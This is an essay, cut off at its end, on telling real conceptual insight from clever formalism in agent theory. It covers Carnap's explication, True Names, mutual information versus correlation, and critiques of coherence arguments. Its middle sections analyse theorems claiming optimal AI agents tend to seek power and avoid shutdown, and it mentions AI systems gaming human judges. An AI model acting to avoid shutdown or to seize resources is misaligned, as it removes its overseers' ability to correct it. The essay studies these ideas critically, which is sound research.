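# Telling genuine conceptual insight from clever formalism in agent theory

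## What it means for a formal definition to capture a concept

Agent theory is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how idealized agents reason, choose and model the world. It starts from ordinary words such as "agent", "goal", "world model" and "optimization". People easily apply these words to a chess player or a burglar, but have trouble applying them to a thermostat or an ant colony. The essay *A phylogeny of agents* describes how an economist watching ants follow a chemical trail sees a market, a biologist sees an organism and a cognitive scientist sees an information processor. Each has models that work, and the ordinary meaning of "agent" does not settle what kind of agent the colony really is.

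A formal definition is a mathematical object that a theorist offers as a replacement for an intuitive concept, such as agent or goal. Some formal definitions serve the purposes of the old word better than the word did. Others only attach a familiar word to tidy mathematics, and theorems about them teach the reader nothing about agents or goals, even when their titles suggest otherwise. Both kinds come with theorems and, usually, correct proofs, so a judge can't tell them apart by checking the proofs. The judge has to ask whether the word in the theorem still means what a reader would take it to mean.

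People want such definitions for two main reasons. First, proving that a system has no goal of its own requires a definition of a goal. The second reason is practical. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their rules, and they would like to examine a trained system and find out what its goals are. Intuitions formed from dealing with people and animals may be a poor guide there.

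### Policies and utility functions

A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does after each possible history of observations and actions. Suppose that each morning Ada sees whether the sky is cloudy or clear, then takes her umbrella or leaves it at home. For a single morning she has four possible policies: always take it, never take it, take it only when it's cloudy, or take it only when it's clear. Over two mornings there are ten possible histories, two on the first morning and eight on the second, when she has seen two skies and made one choice. She therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies.

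A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the chooser acts as if maximizing the expected number. Suppose staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to Ada, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 8, and getting wet is worth 0. Rain follows half of cloudy mornings and a tenth of clear ones. Taking the umbrella always gives her 8, while leaving it gives an expected 5 on a cloudy morning and 9 on a clear one, so her best policy is to take it only on cloudy mornings. The definition includes the words "as if" because Ada need not have these numbers in her head, and any value between 5 and 9 in place of the 8 would lead to the same choices.

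The word "policy" carries few expectations from ordinary life, and hardly anyone disputes its definition. Utility functions are easier to dispute, because theorists use them to stand for what someone wants. *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), an essay on the concepts needed to make AI systems do what people want, describes an agent that regards itself as unfinished, suspects that even its ways of finding its own faults are faulty, and therefore welcomes correction from outside. Most people can roughly picture that state of mind, but according to the essay, a utility function recovers only some of the properties that make that state of mind attractive. Ada's numbers, for example, rank dry against wet, but nothing in them corresponds to the thought that the ranking might be a mistake.

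### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how an exact concept can replace an inexact one. He called this procedure explication and described it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies explication as a "transformative" analysis, meaning that the philosopher changes the concept and does not merely take it apart.

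Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides explication into two phases. The theorist first makes the old concept as clear as possible by informal means, such as listing cases where it plainly applies and cases where it plainly does not, and separating the senses of an ambiguous word. For instance, the logician Alfred Tarski defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend". The theorist then introduces the new concept, with explicit rules for its use inside a target theory.

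Carnap used four criteria, all matters of degree, to judge a concept meant to replace a less exact one. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. Exactness requires explicit rules that tie the new concept into a well-connected system of other concepts. Fruitfulness depends on how many general statements the concept helps to formulate, whether empirical laws in the sciences or theorems in logic. Simplicity of the definition and of the laws that contain the concept matters least, and Carnap used it to choose between candidates that do well on the other three criteria.

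Carnap's stock example is the fish. The everyday concept of fish once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap labelled *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes them. Judged only by similarity to the everyday concept, this is a bad definition, since it gets a clear case wrong. Zoologists preferred it because they could state many more general truths about *piscis* than about anything closer to the everyday concept.

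Two of the criteria, fruitfulness and similarity to the old concept, conflict. In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) argue that this is inevitable. A new concept is fruitful when it delivers results that the old one could not, and it can only do that by differing from the old one. On their view, a fruitful explication aims at some mismatch, so a theorist who tries to satisfy both criteria is in an inherently paradoxical position. Making a concept more exact also makes it less similar to the original. Their example is Aristotle's theory of deduction, which grew out of the debating practices of Plato's Academy. Aristotle's general definition of a deductive argument excluded induction, analogy and argument from example, all of which debaters regularly used. His formal system then allowed only arguments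 with two premises and a conclusion, each in one of four fixed forms such as "All A is B".

Since a mismatch between a formal definition and the old concept can be a merit, a judge needs a way to tell when it is a failure. Dutilh Novaes and Reck suggest comparing what falls under each concept. A definition overgenerates when it includes things that the old concept excludes, and undergenerates when it excludes things that the old concept includes. This comparison finds the mismatches, but the judge still has to ask what was gained from each one. Zoology gained a good deal from excluding whales from the fish. A definition of "agent" that counted every falling rock as an agent would need to have a comparable benefit.

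Carnap's work on confirmation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, shows how a formal definition can be useful even when it doesn't match ordinary usage. Scientists speak of evidence "confirming" a hypothesis, but the philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few harmless-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap eventually separated two concepts that the word covers. Evidence E absolutely confirms hypothesis H when the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold, and it incrementally confirms H when E raises the probability of H. If the threshold is 0.5, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.2 confirms it incrementally but not absolutely, and evidence that lowers another's from 0.95 to 0.9 confirms it absolutely but not incrementally. Some of Hempel's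 assumptions hold for one concept and some for the other, and the absurd conclusion follows only if the two are confused, which a list of examples of the word "confirm" would not have revealed.

Peter Strawson objected that a philosopher who replaces a concept has changed the subject and left the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that the original problem often exists only because the words are vague, and disappears when they are replaced. In agent theory, neither is right in every case. Somebody who asks whether an AI system has a goal usually wants to know what it will steer towards when circumstances change. A replacement for "goal" that doesn't help answer that question has changed the subject, however fruitful it is elsewhere. If it does help, losing a few everyday uses of the word hardly matters.

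### True Names

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), sets a stricter standard in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He illustrates the need for it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, and it produced many tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it produced lumps of steel. Number and weight had been fair proxies for useful nails until the factory had a reason to maximize them, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. Wentworth expects an AI system trained on human judgements of good and bad to fail in the same way, either by learning to produce what looks good to the judges or by learning a goal that agrees with their judgements during training but not elsewhere.

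Wentworth argues that some definitions hold up under optimization, though many people conclude that every definition is a proxy that will eventually break. In his example from electronics, a device whose stray radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals can still leak secrets to a clever eavesdropper, but a device with zero mutual information between the two cannot. He calls a definition like mutual information a True Name, a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under strong optimization and in new settings. He thinks alignment needs True Names for goals, optimization, world models and several other parts of agency.

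An obvious reply is that no engineer can bring mutual information to exactly zero, or verify from a finite sample that it is zero. Both points are correct, but the argument does not depend on exactness. Let u(x) be the true value of an option x and let v(x) be a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε. Take the option x′ that scores best on the proxy and the option x* that is truly best. Then

u(x′) ≥ v(x′) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε.

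However hard anyone optimizes the proxy, they lose at most 2ε. The number of nails, by contrast, tracked usefulness well among the nails that factories ordinarily made but very badly among thumbtacks, and rewarding it led the factory to make thumbtacks. So a True Name may be approximate, provided that it stays close wherever optimization can lead. The reply still has some force, because a theorem covers only what somebody thought to include in the model. For example, a proof about the radio signal gives no protection against an eavesdropper who listens to the casing vibrate.

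Wentworth's "real acid test" for a True Name is to prove, and also confirm by experiment, that systems satisfying the definition have the other properties people expect of the concept. Suppose a theorist defines "goal" without mentioning obstacles. There is some reason to trust the definition if it implies that a system with a goal will find another route when someone blocks the first, and if real systems that meet the definition behave that way. Similarly, physicists can measure force by how far a spring stretches, and they trust this measure to carry over to new situations because it has a steady relation to mass and acceleration.

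The acid test resembles Carnap's fruitfulness in requiring a definition to yield more than its designer put in. Wentworth and Carnap disagree about uniqueness. Carnap held, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, that an inexact concept has no "correct" replacement, only replacements that serve a given purpose better or worse, and several may coexist. Wentworth expects a True Name to recur, so that a theorist could abstract the same one from many different instances. That is a claim about the world as well as about method, and it may be false of any particular concept.

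People can sometimes succeed in practice without a True Name. Wentworth himself points out that competitive markets and reputation produced decent nails long before economists had a robust theory of either, and that people correctly believed one-time pad encryption was secure before anyone could prove it. But he worries that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and could not tell in advance which parts mattered.

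### Whether there is anything sharp to find

All of this assumes that "agent" or "rationality" refers to something exact. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this assumption "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. He described it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write an equation for momentum and prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable to biology, but no biologist can compute an organism's fitness from a short formula over its basic traits, because it depends on more or less everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. He argued that the intelligence of humans and animals is messy, and so is that of neural networks, the closest thing engineers have built.

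Sceptics about True Names have asked what the True Name of a crab would be, or of a ghost. "Crab" is a useful word for a rough cluster of animals, and a mathematician would waste effort looking for its essence. The sceptics also worry that a theorist may find an exact concept that isn't the one people need. For example, one theory describes agents that build successors and prove theorems about them, but people care about whether the successors behave well, which may have little to do with proof.

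One answer is that most concepts look messy before somebody gets them right. Newton's early notes on optics were largely lists of facts, and "heat" was once as unpromising as "agent" is now. The present mess is therefore only weak evidence for or against a sharp concept. Another answer is that the comparison with fitness is fair but does no harm. Biologists who cannot compute an organism's fitness from its traits still have an exact mathematical theory of how differences in fitness change a population, and they have used it to build the theory of kin selection. Agent theory might do very well with a concept like that. It is still doubtful how far one can reason from such a concept, because long chains of reasoning need steps that hold almost without exception, and a rough concept supports only conclusions close to the cases it came from.

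Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a position nearer to the sceptics in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He holds that "intelligence" and "understanding" do not work in AI the way mass and charge work in physics, since people keep revising them as new systems appear. One earlier survey had collected some seventy definitions of intelligence. Nguyen lists features that come in degrees, such as learning, planning, abstraction and efficiency, rather than adding another definition. He thinks much of the disagreement over whether language models are intelligent arises because people use the same word while attending to different features. He regards the existing mathematical accounts of intelligence as idealizations worth studying but denies that they are foundations.

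In a comment under Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo wrote that he now endorses something very close to the realism he had once criticized. His change of mind doesn't settle the question, but it does suggest that the analogies give little reason to choose either side. People who start from physics expect a sharp concept, while those who start from biology or sociology do not, and neither side has an independent reason for its starting point. It seems better to ask whether each concept can be made sharp, one at a time. "Policy" is already sharp, "crab" will probably never be, and "goal" could go either way.

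### The verdicts open to a judge

A formal definition captures a concept if it agrees with the clear cases, or gains something worthwhile by departing from them, and if the systems that satisfy it turn out to have other expected properties that the designer did not build in. This judgment is always relative to a purpose, and a new case can overturn it.

The definition fails to capture the concept if it leaves out a property that the purpose requires, though it may still be useful. A utility function represents Ada's umbrella habits perfectly well, for example, but a theorist would be wrong to treat it as a complete account of wanting.

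Finally, there may be no sharp concept to capture. Failed attempts at a definition are only weak evidence of this, because one would also see them shortly before a success. An explanation of why the word covers several things, like the one Carnap found for "confirm", is stronger evidence, and a theorist may then still be able to define each one separately. Giving up the word can also have drawbacks. *A hermeneutic net for agency* contrasts "anger", which people who design AI systems can drop without loss, with "wanting", which they cannot, because any system that plans has something that determines what its plans are for. A theorist who bans the word tends to bring the idea back under another label, with less care.

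## Writing down what the definition must do before doing the mathematics

A theorist who has already proved several theorems about a definition is badly placed to judge it, because after all that work it is tempting to decide that the concept called for exactly those results. A judge should therefore start with what the theorist wanted from the definition before doing any mathematics. If the theorist never wrote that down, the judge can do so now, ideally before reading the proofs. The record should list cases, uses and expected consequences.

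An explication begins with clear examples and non-examples, but the list of cases should also be varied and include some doubtful ones that the definition may settle either way. In *Math That Clicks*, Alexander Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, imagines a castaway who has to define what it means to gain information about a hypothesis. The castaway thinks about watching coin flips and growing surer of the coin's true bias, and proposes that one gains information about a hypothesis when its probability goes up. This also fits his other cases, memorizing history facts and hearing a friend's address. But suppose an astronomer who trusts Newton's theory learns that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way the theory cannot explain, and her probability for the theory falls from 0.95 to 0.4. By the castaway's formula she has gained −0.55 units of information about the theory, though she has learned a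 great deal about it. The castaway's cases were all genuine examples of gaining information, but they included only people who became more confident.

Wentworth advises working out a concept for one use at a time and then unifying the results, which he compares to triangulating a point on a map. He does not expect a good definition from fewer than three uses. He picks uses that differ as much as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. For "information", these might be keeping a message secret, sending a message efficiently, and making a decision.

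Measuring information in bits works well for the first two uses but causes trouble for the third, decisions. Suppose someone must guess a number between 1 and 10 and pays the square of the error. Learning whether the number is above or below 5½ gives one bit of information, and so does learning whether it is odd or even. Yet the first fact cuts the expected payment from 8.25 to 2, and the second only cuts it to 8. Wentworth answers that bits are still the right measure, and that the two kinds of fact differ in how much else in the world depends on them. The rough height of a wall determines whether its shadow reaches the neighbour's lawn and whether a bookshelf fits inside, while hardly anything depends on whether it has an odd number of bricks. Whether or not a theorist accepts that answer, the question would not have come up without the third use.

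Wentworth's acid test will later check the consequences we expect the definition to have, for instance that an eavesdropper can do no better than guess if a leaked signal contains no information about the message. If we write these down before doing the mathematics, we may find that the formula doesn't satisfy one of them, and then we have to give up either the formula or the intuition. A list written after the proofs will include only consequences that hold.

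Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who came from theoretical computer science, attributes skipping this step to a habit he calls "obsessive formalization". After months of slippery informal argument, a researcher rushes to an improvised mathematical definition, is relieved to be doing proper mathematics again, and starts to study the definition instead of the idea. Shimi says he did this himself when he published a formal definition of goal-directedness, as Wentworth pointed out. He also wrote an essay arguing that he could understand goal-directedness without looking at applications, which he later decided was wrong. The only remedy he offers is to return repeatedly to the original intuitions and applications and try to break the definition. He warns that his advice could harm philosophers and social scientists, who he thinks tend to formalize too little.

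### Fitting a formula to a few intuitions

The exchange with Shimi led Wentworth to write *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, about a mistake one could call intuition-fitting. A theorist lists a few things that ought to be true of a concept, finds a formula that makes them true, and takes the formula to be the concept. The definition is ad hoc if many other formulas would have fitted the list equally well.

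Wentworth illustrates this with an invented story about Bell Telephone. Somebody wants to measure how much information one variable contains about another, and Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, ρ(X, Y)². The measure has sensible properties: it is 0 when there is no information, a value of 1 means that either variable determines the other, and it is symmetric in X and Y. Bell's engineers rely on zero correlation to protect military messages, and their system leaks for the same reason as the device with the stray radio signal.

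Correlation can be zero even when a signal leaks information about a message. Let the message X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be Y = X². X and XY = X³ both average 0, so the covariance and the correlation are 0. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows the message, and one who sees Y = 1 has only two messages left to choose from. Seeing Y raises her chance of guessing correctly from one third to two thirds. Claude Shannon's mutual information does measure the leak. It is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in communicating the other. Communicating X takes log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits on average, and ⅔ × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits once Y is known, so the mutual information is about 0.918 bits.

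Pearson's three properties are all correct, but they don't imply what the engineers needed. The list includes "if there is no information, the formula gives 0", whereas secrecy depends on the converse. The list also fails to single out ρ², because ρ(eˣ, eʸ)², the squared correlation of the exponentials of the two variables, has all three properties too. In the example it is about 0.066, while ρ² is 0. A theorist who picked ρ² therefore had no reason to expect it to behave well in a case the list didn't cover. Bell could keep adding requirements that X², sin Y and so on be uncorrelated too. Requiring this for every function of X and every function of Y is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information.

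Wentworth borrows a comparison from Shimi, in which the intuitive arguments are equations and the definition is their solution. With a few approximations, mutual information is the only solution to Shannon's argument about saved bits. So if people expect information to have some further property, either mutual information has it or their expectation was wrong. One of Wentworth's readers asked why there should be a single right formula. He replied that there need not be. A whole family of formulas may satisfy the arguments, just as an equation can describe a circle instead of a point, and if an intuition is vague, the mathematics should be vague in the same places. But he objects to choosing one member of the family and treating it as the answer.

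A formula can be good even when the arguments given for it are weak. The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from the mean, but the average absolute distance seems just as natural a measure of spread, and people sometimes defend squaring only by saying that it makes calculation easier. A better argument comes from adding up independent copies of a variable. Suppose one variable is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and another is 0 half the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. The average absolute distance from the mean is 1 for both, but the variances are 1 and 2. The sum of a hundred independent copies is typically about 10 away from zero for the first variable and about 14 for the second, a difference that can be predicted from the variances but not from the average absolute distances. If a definition seems ad hoc, there is a gap in the argument for it,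 which a better argument may fill.

### Information that nobody can use

Mutual information also has a problem, which a commenter on Wentworth's essay pointed out. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string from which nobody knows how to recover the input. Suppose Z is a random 256-bit number, and one device emits hash(Z) while another emits hash(Z + 1), each 256 bits long. The two strings share over 250 bits of mutual information, because the first almost determines Z, and Z determines the second. But an eavesdropper with only the first string has no feasible way to compute the second, so the leak is harmless in practice even though it is nearly total by Shannon's measure. Much real cryptography relies on this kind of difficulty.

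Mutual information does set the limit on how fast anyone can send messages through a noisy channel, as another commenter answered, but that limit assumes unlimited computing power and concerns a different use. A better reply is to define the information that a particular kind of observer can use. One such definition, predictive V-information, starts from a set V of permitted methods of prediction. It is the average number of bits the best method in V needs to describe Y without seeing X, minus the number the best method in V needs after seeing X. If V contains every possible method, the result is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only methods that a real computer could run in a reasonable time, the hashed strings share almost no information. If V contains only straight-line predictions with an error margin of fixed width, the result is ρ² multiplied by a constant that depends on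 the spread of Y, so Pearson's formula was the right one for an eavesdropper limited to those predictions.

Usable information isn't symmetric, since computing hash(Z) from Z is easy but recovering Z from hash(Z) is infeasible. Symmetry was one of the sensible properties in the story, and insisting on it would have ruled out the concept needed for secret-keeping. The drawback of the new definition is that one must specify the observer, and no choice of V is right for every purpose.

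It also helps to record whether a definition counts too much or too little. Correlation misses information that is there, and mutual information counts information that nobody can extract. Zero mutual information is therefore a safe guarantee of secrecy, though a stricter one than necessary. But this overcounting is a problem for proving that an agent knows something, because high mutual information between its internal state and the location of its food does not show that it can find the food.

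### Definitional fiat

Intuition-fitting starts from too few requirements, while definitional fiat states none and relies on the name to suggest that the formalism captures the concept. The classic complaint about definitional fiat comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. His *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL that AI programmers of the time gave their programs and data structures. According to a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

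McDermott also criticized a program that represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node named HAPPINESS to a node named STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on McDermott's test, renames the second node G1073. The program runs exactly as before, but the statement that happiness is a G1073 seems much less wise.

The same goes for theorems. Renaming the terms cannot make a proof invalid, so the test only shows how much of a theorem's apparent content came from the reader's knowledge of English. A crude version of the test is unfair, because someone who has never met probability would find its axioms unimpressive under any name. Turner's version in *Math That Clicks* avoids this by hiding the suggestive notation and showing the mathematics to a person who already knows the concept, to see whether they recognize it. The definition of a derivative does well, since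 a reader can recognize an instantaneous rate of change in it. Turner also gave the example of a contraction, which he described as a function that brings points closer together. A commenter replied that this isn't quite what the mathematical term means. A contraction must shrink every distance by at least some fixed proportion, and the main theorem about contractions fails for functions that merely bring points closer. So even a name that passes the test can leave out a condition the theorem depends on.

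### The word "power" in a theorem

Turner is also responsible for the best-known definition in agent theory on which to try all this. Some people worry that advanced AI systems will seek power whatever their goals are, since power helps with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to make the claim precise. Their setting is a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, a reward function R that gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write V*(s, γ) for the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s under R. Given a probability distribution D over reward functions, they define

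POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. They subtract R(s) because the agent had no control over starting in s, and the factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is thus a scaled average, over many possible goals, of how well the agent could do from here.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state, which it can never leave, has POWER ½, the average value of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has POWER ⅔, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

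These values depend on D. If D gives all its weight to a goal that rewards only being shut down, shutdown has the greatest POWER. So Turner and colleagues prove results about "most" reward functions, meaning that they take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count. Suppose a machine maximises its long-run average reward and must choose between switching off for ever and staying on, after which it can settle in room A or room B. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. In four of them, one of the rooms gets the 3, so the machine does best by staying on. The general proofs pair reward functions up. If one part of the environment contains a copy of another part, with something left over, then swapping states turns every reward function that favours the smaller part into one that favours the larger part. At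 least as many of the reassigned reward functions therefore favour the larger part as favour the smaller.

From this they derive that states with more options have at least as much POWER for most reward functions, and that for most reward functions an agent maximizing average reward avoids any particular dead end, including shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

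Turner and colleagues do argue for the word "power". They start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they give cases: money is useful for many goals, and a physically restrained person can pursue few. They also compare POWER with an existing measure called empowerment, which gives counterintuitive results in several small environments where POWER does not. This is much better than simply declaring that the quantity is power. But their result about avoiding shutdown concerns which actions are optimal, and it would hold even if nobody had defined POWER. An action that leads to more POWER can even be less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with POWER ¾ and is optimal with probability ⅓, while another leads to a state with POWER ⅔ and is optimal with probability ⅔. The claim that optimal policies tend to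 seek POWER is therefore substantive, and it needs conditions on the environment.

If POWER were renamed G0034, as in McDermott's test, a reader who knew the philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve goals would probably still recognize it. A reader thinking of coups and monopolies would not, because the definition doesn't refer to anyone else over whom the agent has power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone. Listing the definition's uses first would have separated the question of whether an agent will tend to keep its options open from the question of whether it will take control away from people. The theorems address only the first question, although the paper's title suggests both.

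Thorstad (2026) presses this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent that seeks power in the formal sense is trying to be in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. His second objection is to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem now implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the toy example, replacing "off" with ten dream states puts the highest reward there in ten cases out of twelve. One could accept this, but then adding harmless states is an easy remedy for the danger. Or one could say that a sensible agent would value the dream states about equally because they are so alike, but then counting states was never a good guide to what agents will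 do.

A similar objection came up in online discussion of the theorems. One can redescribe any of these environments so that each state includes a log of every action so far, with the same number of actions always available. The agent's situation is unchanged, but now every state has equally many futures, and when rewards are independent every state has the same POWER. The person who replied agreed, and added that most goals then favour no particular behaviour unless one restricts which goals count. So the result seems to depend on a prior judgment about which differences between states an agent could care about. That judgment may be reasonable, since few goals concern the contents of a log, but it doesn't come from the theorem.

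Thorstad also doubts that the proportion of reassigned reward functions is much evidence about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The swapped values are also possible, but it would be odd to say that he might easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder as options multiplies the bad arrangements without making him any more likely to have one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Thorstad's example doesn't show that training will produce good values either, and how often it produces bad ones is an empirical question.

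Bounded agents raise a difficulty much like the one with hashes. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so the definition absurdly implies that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant in an appendix that replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random can expect the average of a single random reward. Once it knows how to reach three of five final states, it can expect the best of three rewards, and with full knowledge the best of five. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected values are ½, ¾ and ⅚, so under this variant an agent gains power by learning.

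Turner came to see the reliance on optimal policies as the main weakness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops that reliance and proves similar results for any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its reward function. Turner has since written that the newer paper, unlike the original, might apply to realistic agents and training. He remains proud of the original within its scope, but has added disclaimers that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. The newer theorems still count rearrangements, so Dreamland is as much a problem for them as for the original.

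## Checking that a result does not hold of every system

Turner and colleagues' theorems about POWER need conditions on the environment, so a critic can describe an environment that breaks a condition and see what changes. Other theorems offer no such opening. An empty result is a theorem that holds of every system in its scope, including those meant to fail it, and so gives no information about any of them. Its proof may be correct and its wording impressive, so a judge needs a routine for catching it:

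1. Restate the theorem without its suggestive words, keeping only what the mathematics asserts.
2. Name a system that ought to fail it.
3. See whether that system does fail.
4. If it fails, find the assumption that excludes it, and ask whether the systems of interest satisfy that assumption. If it passes, look for an assumption that would exclude it.

The system in step 2 only has to be conceivable. No real machine violates the conservation of energy, but anyone can describe one that would, so the law isn't empty. By contrast, theorists once counted Pareto optimality in favour of AIXI, an idealized learning agent, until others proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the same sense.

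### A utility function for a twitching robot

A well-known argument about advanced AI starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences between gambles obey a few axioms acts as if it is maximizing expected utility. According to the argument, people who break the axioms will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. A superintelligent system would avoid such trades, so it will maximize expected utility. Many readers then picture a machine that relentlessly pursues some goal.

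Without the suggestive words, the conclusion is that there is some function from outcomes to numbers whose average no other policy can raise above the level the system achieves. A robot that does nothing except twitch ought to fail this, if the theorem is about pursuing goals. But take any policy π, let H be a complete history of observations and actions, and define

U(H) = 1 if every action in H is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

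A system that follows π gets 1 whatever it observes, and no policy can average more than 1. So the system maximizes U, and so does the twitching robot. The same is true of a contrary Ada who takes her umbrella only on clear mornings, and each of her 1,024 policies for two mornings maximizes a utility function of this kind. Every policy also maximizes a function that assigns 0 to everything, but under U, any policy that departs from π in a history that might occur averages less than 1.

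The construction is older, but the AI researcher Rohin Shah made it central to the debate about AI risk. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, adds two systems to the twitching robot, one that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A" and one that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Most people would deny that any of the three has a goal, yet each maximizes a utility function and can't be exploited. To the objection that these systems are too stupid to matter, Shah replies that a system might contain an excellent model of the world and not use it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the theorem. He concludes that being an expected utility maximizer is a "vacuous constraint" on a system's behaviour.

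Whether the theorem rules out any behaviour depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. She swaps her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, and ends up with the same apple and three cents less. If the outcomes are pieces of fruit, her preferences are inconsistent, but if they are whole histories, she may have wanted exactly this sequence of trades, just as a traveller may want to pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home. The theorem therefore rules out her behaviour only if we assume that she cares about something coarser than her entire history. That kind of assumption may well be true of the systems people build, but it is not one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

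### What the replies add

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between being well modelled as a utility maximizer and seeming goal-directed. Anything can be modelled as a utility maximizer, it argues, but a system for which this is a good model will also seem goal-directed. A theorist who takes this view then has to say what makes a model good, and why U is a bad model of the twitching robot.

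Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument is about logical possibility, when the important question is which behaviour is likely. She also points out that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour, since coherence concerns the fit between the behaviour and the system's own preferences. Her example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Some utility function favours exactly that sequence, but if the assistant wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to end near where they began. A creature that is vague about whether a red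 ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will more probably settle on twelve than come to value one particular sequence of trades.

Grace's point about probability is right, but, as she acknowledges, the pressure she describes acts only on systems that already have something like preferences. She adds that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In a comment on her essay, Richard Ngo argued that it is unclear to begin with what "preferences" means inside a real system. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. One can prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection with health, but a doctor could not design an artificial liver by trying to maximise its health points. Grace tentatively describes an inner preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes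 across many circumstances, but this still defines preferences by behaviour. Without a better account, it is hard to say which systems her argument covers.

Shah's answer to Grace narrowed the disagreement. He accepts that an agent which already cares about fairly simple things has reason to become more coherent. He objected to the earlier step, the inference that an intelligent system cares about something. Others have tried to support that inference with facts about training. Developers grade systems on results, which weeds out a system that runs in circles, even if running in circles maximizes some exotic utility function. This is a reasonable argument for expecting goals, and a better one than the theorem provides. It depends on how developers train systems, so evidence about training can strengthen or weaken it.

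### Afriat's theorem

Economists faced the same difficulty with shoppers, and made utility maximization a substantive claim again by limiting what a utility function may depend on. In the setting of *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), a consumer with a fixed income chooses the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford at given prices, and an economist has a finite list of the prices and the bundles bought. The utility function must assign a number to each bundle, and a bundle with more goods must get a higher number.

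Suppose that when two goods cost 1 and 2, someone buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2). When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys (2, 1). On the first day she spent 1 + 4 = 5, while (2, 1) would have cost only 4. With the spare money she could have had a third of a unit more of each good, so if she was maximizing,

u(1, 2) ≥ u(2⅓, 1⅓) > u(2, 1).

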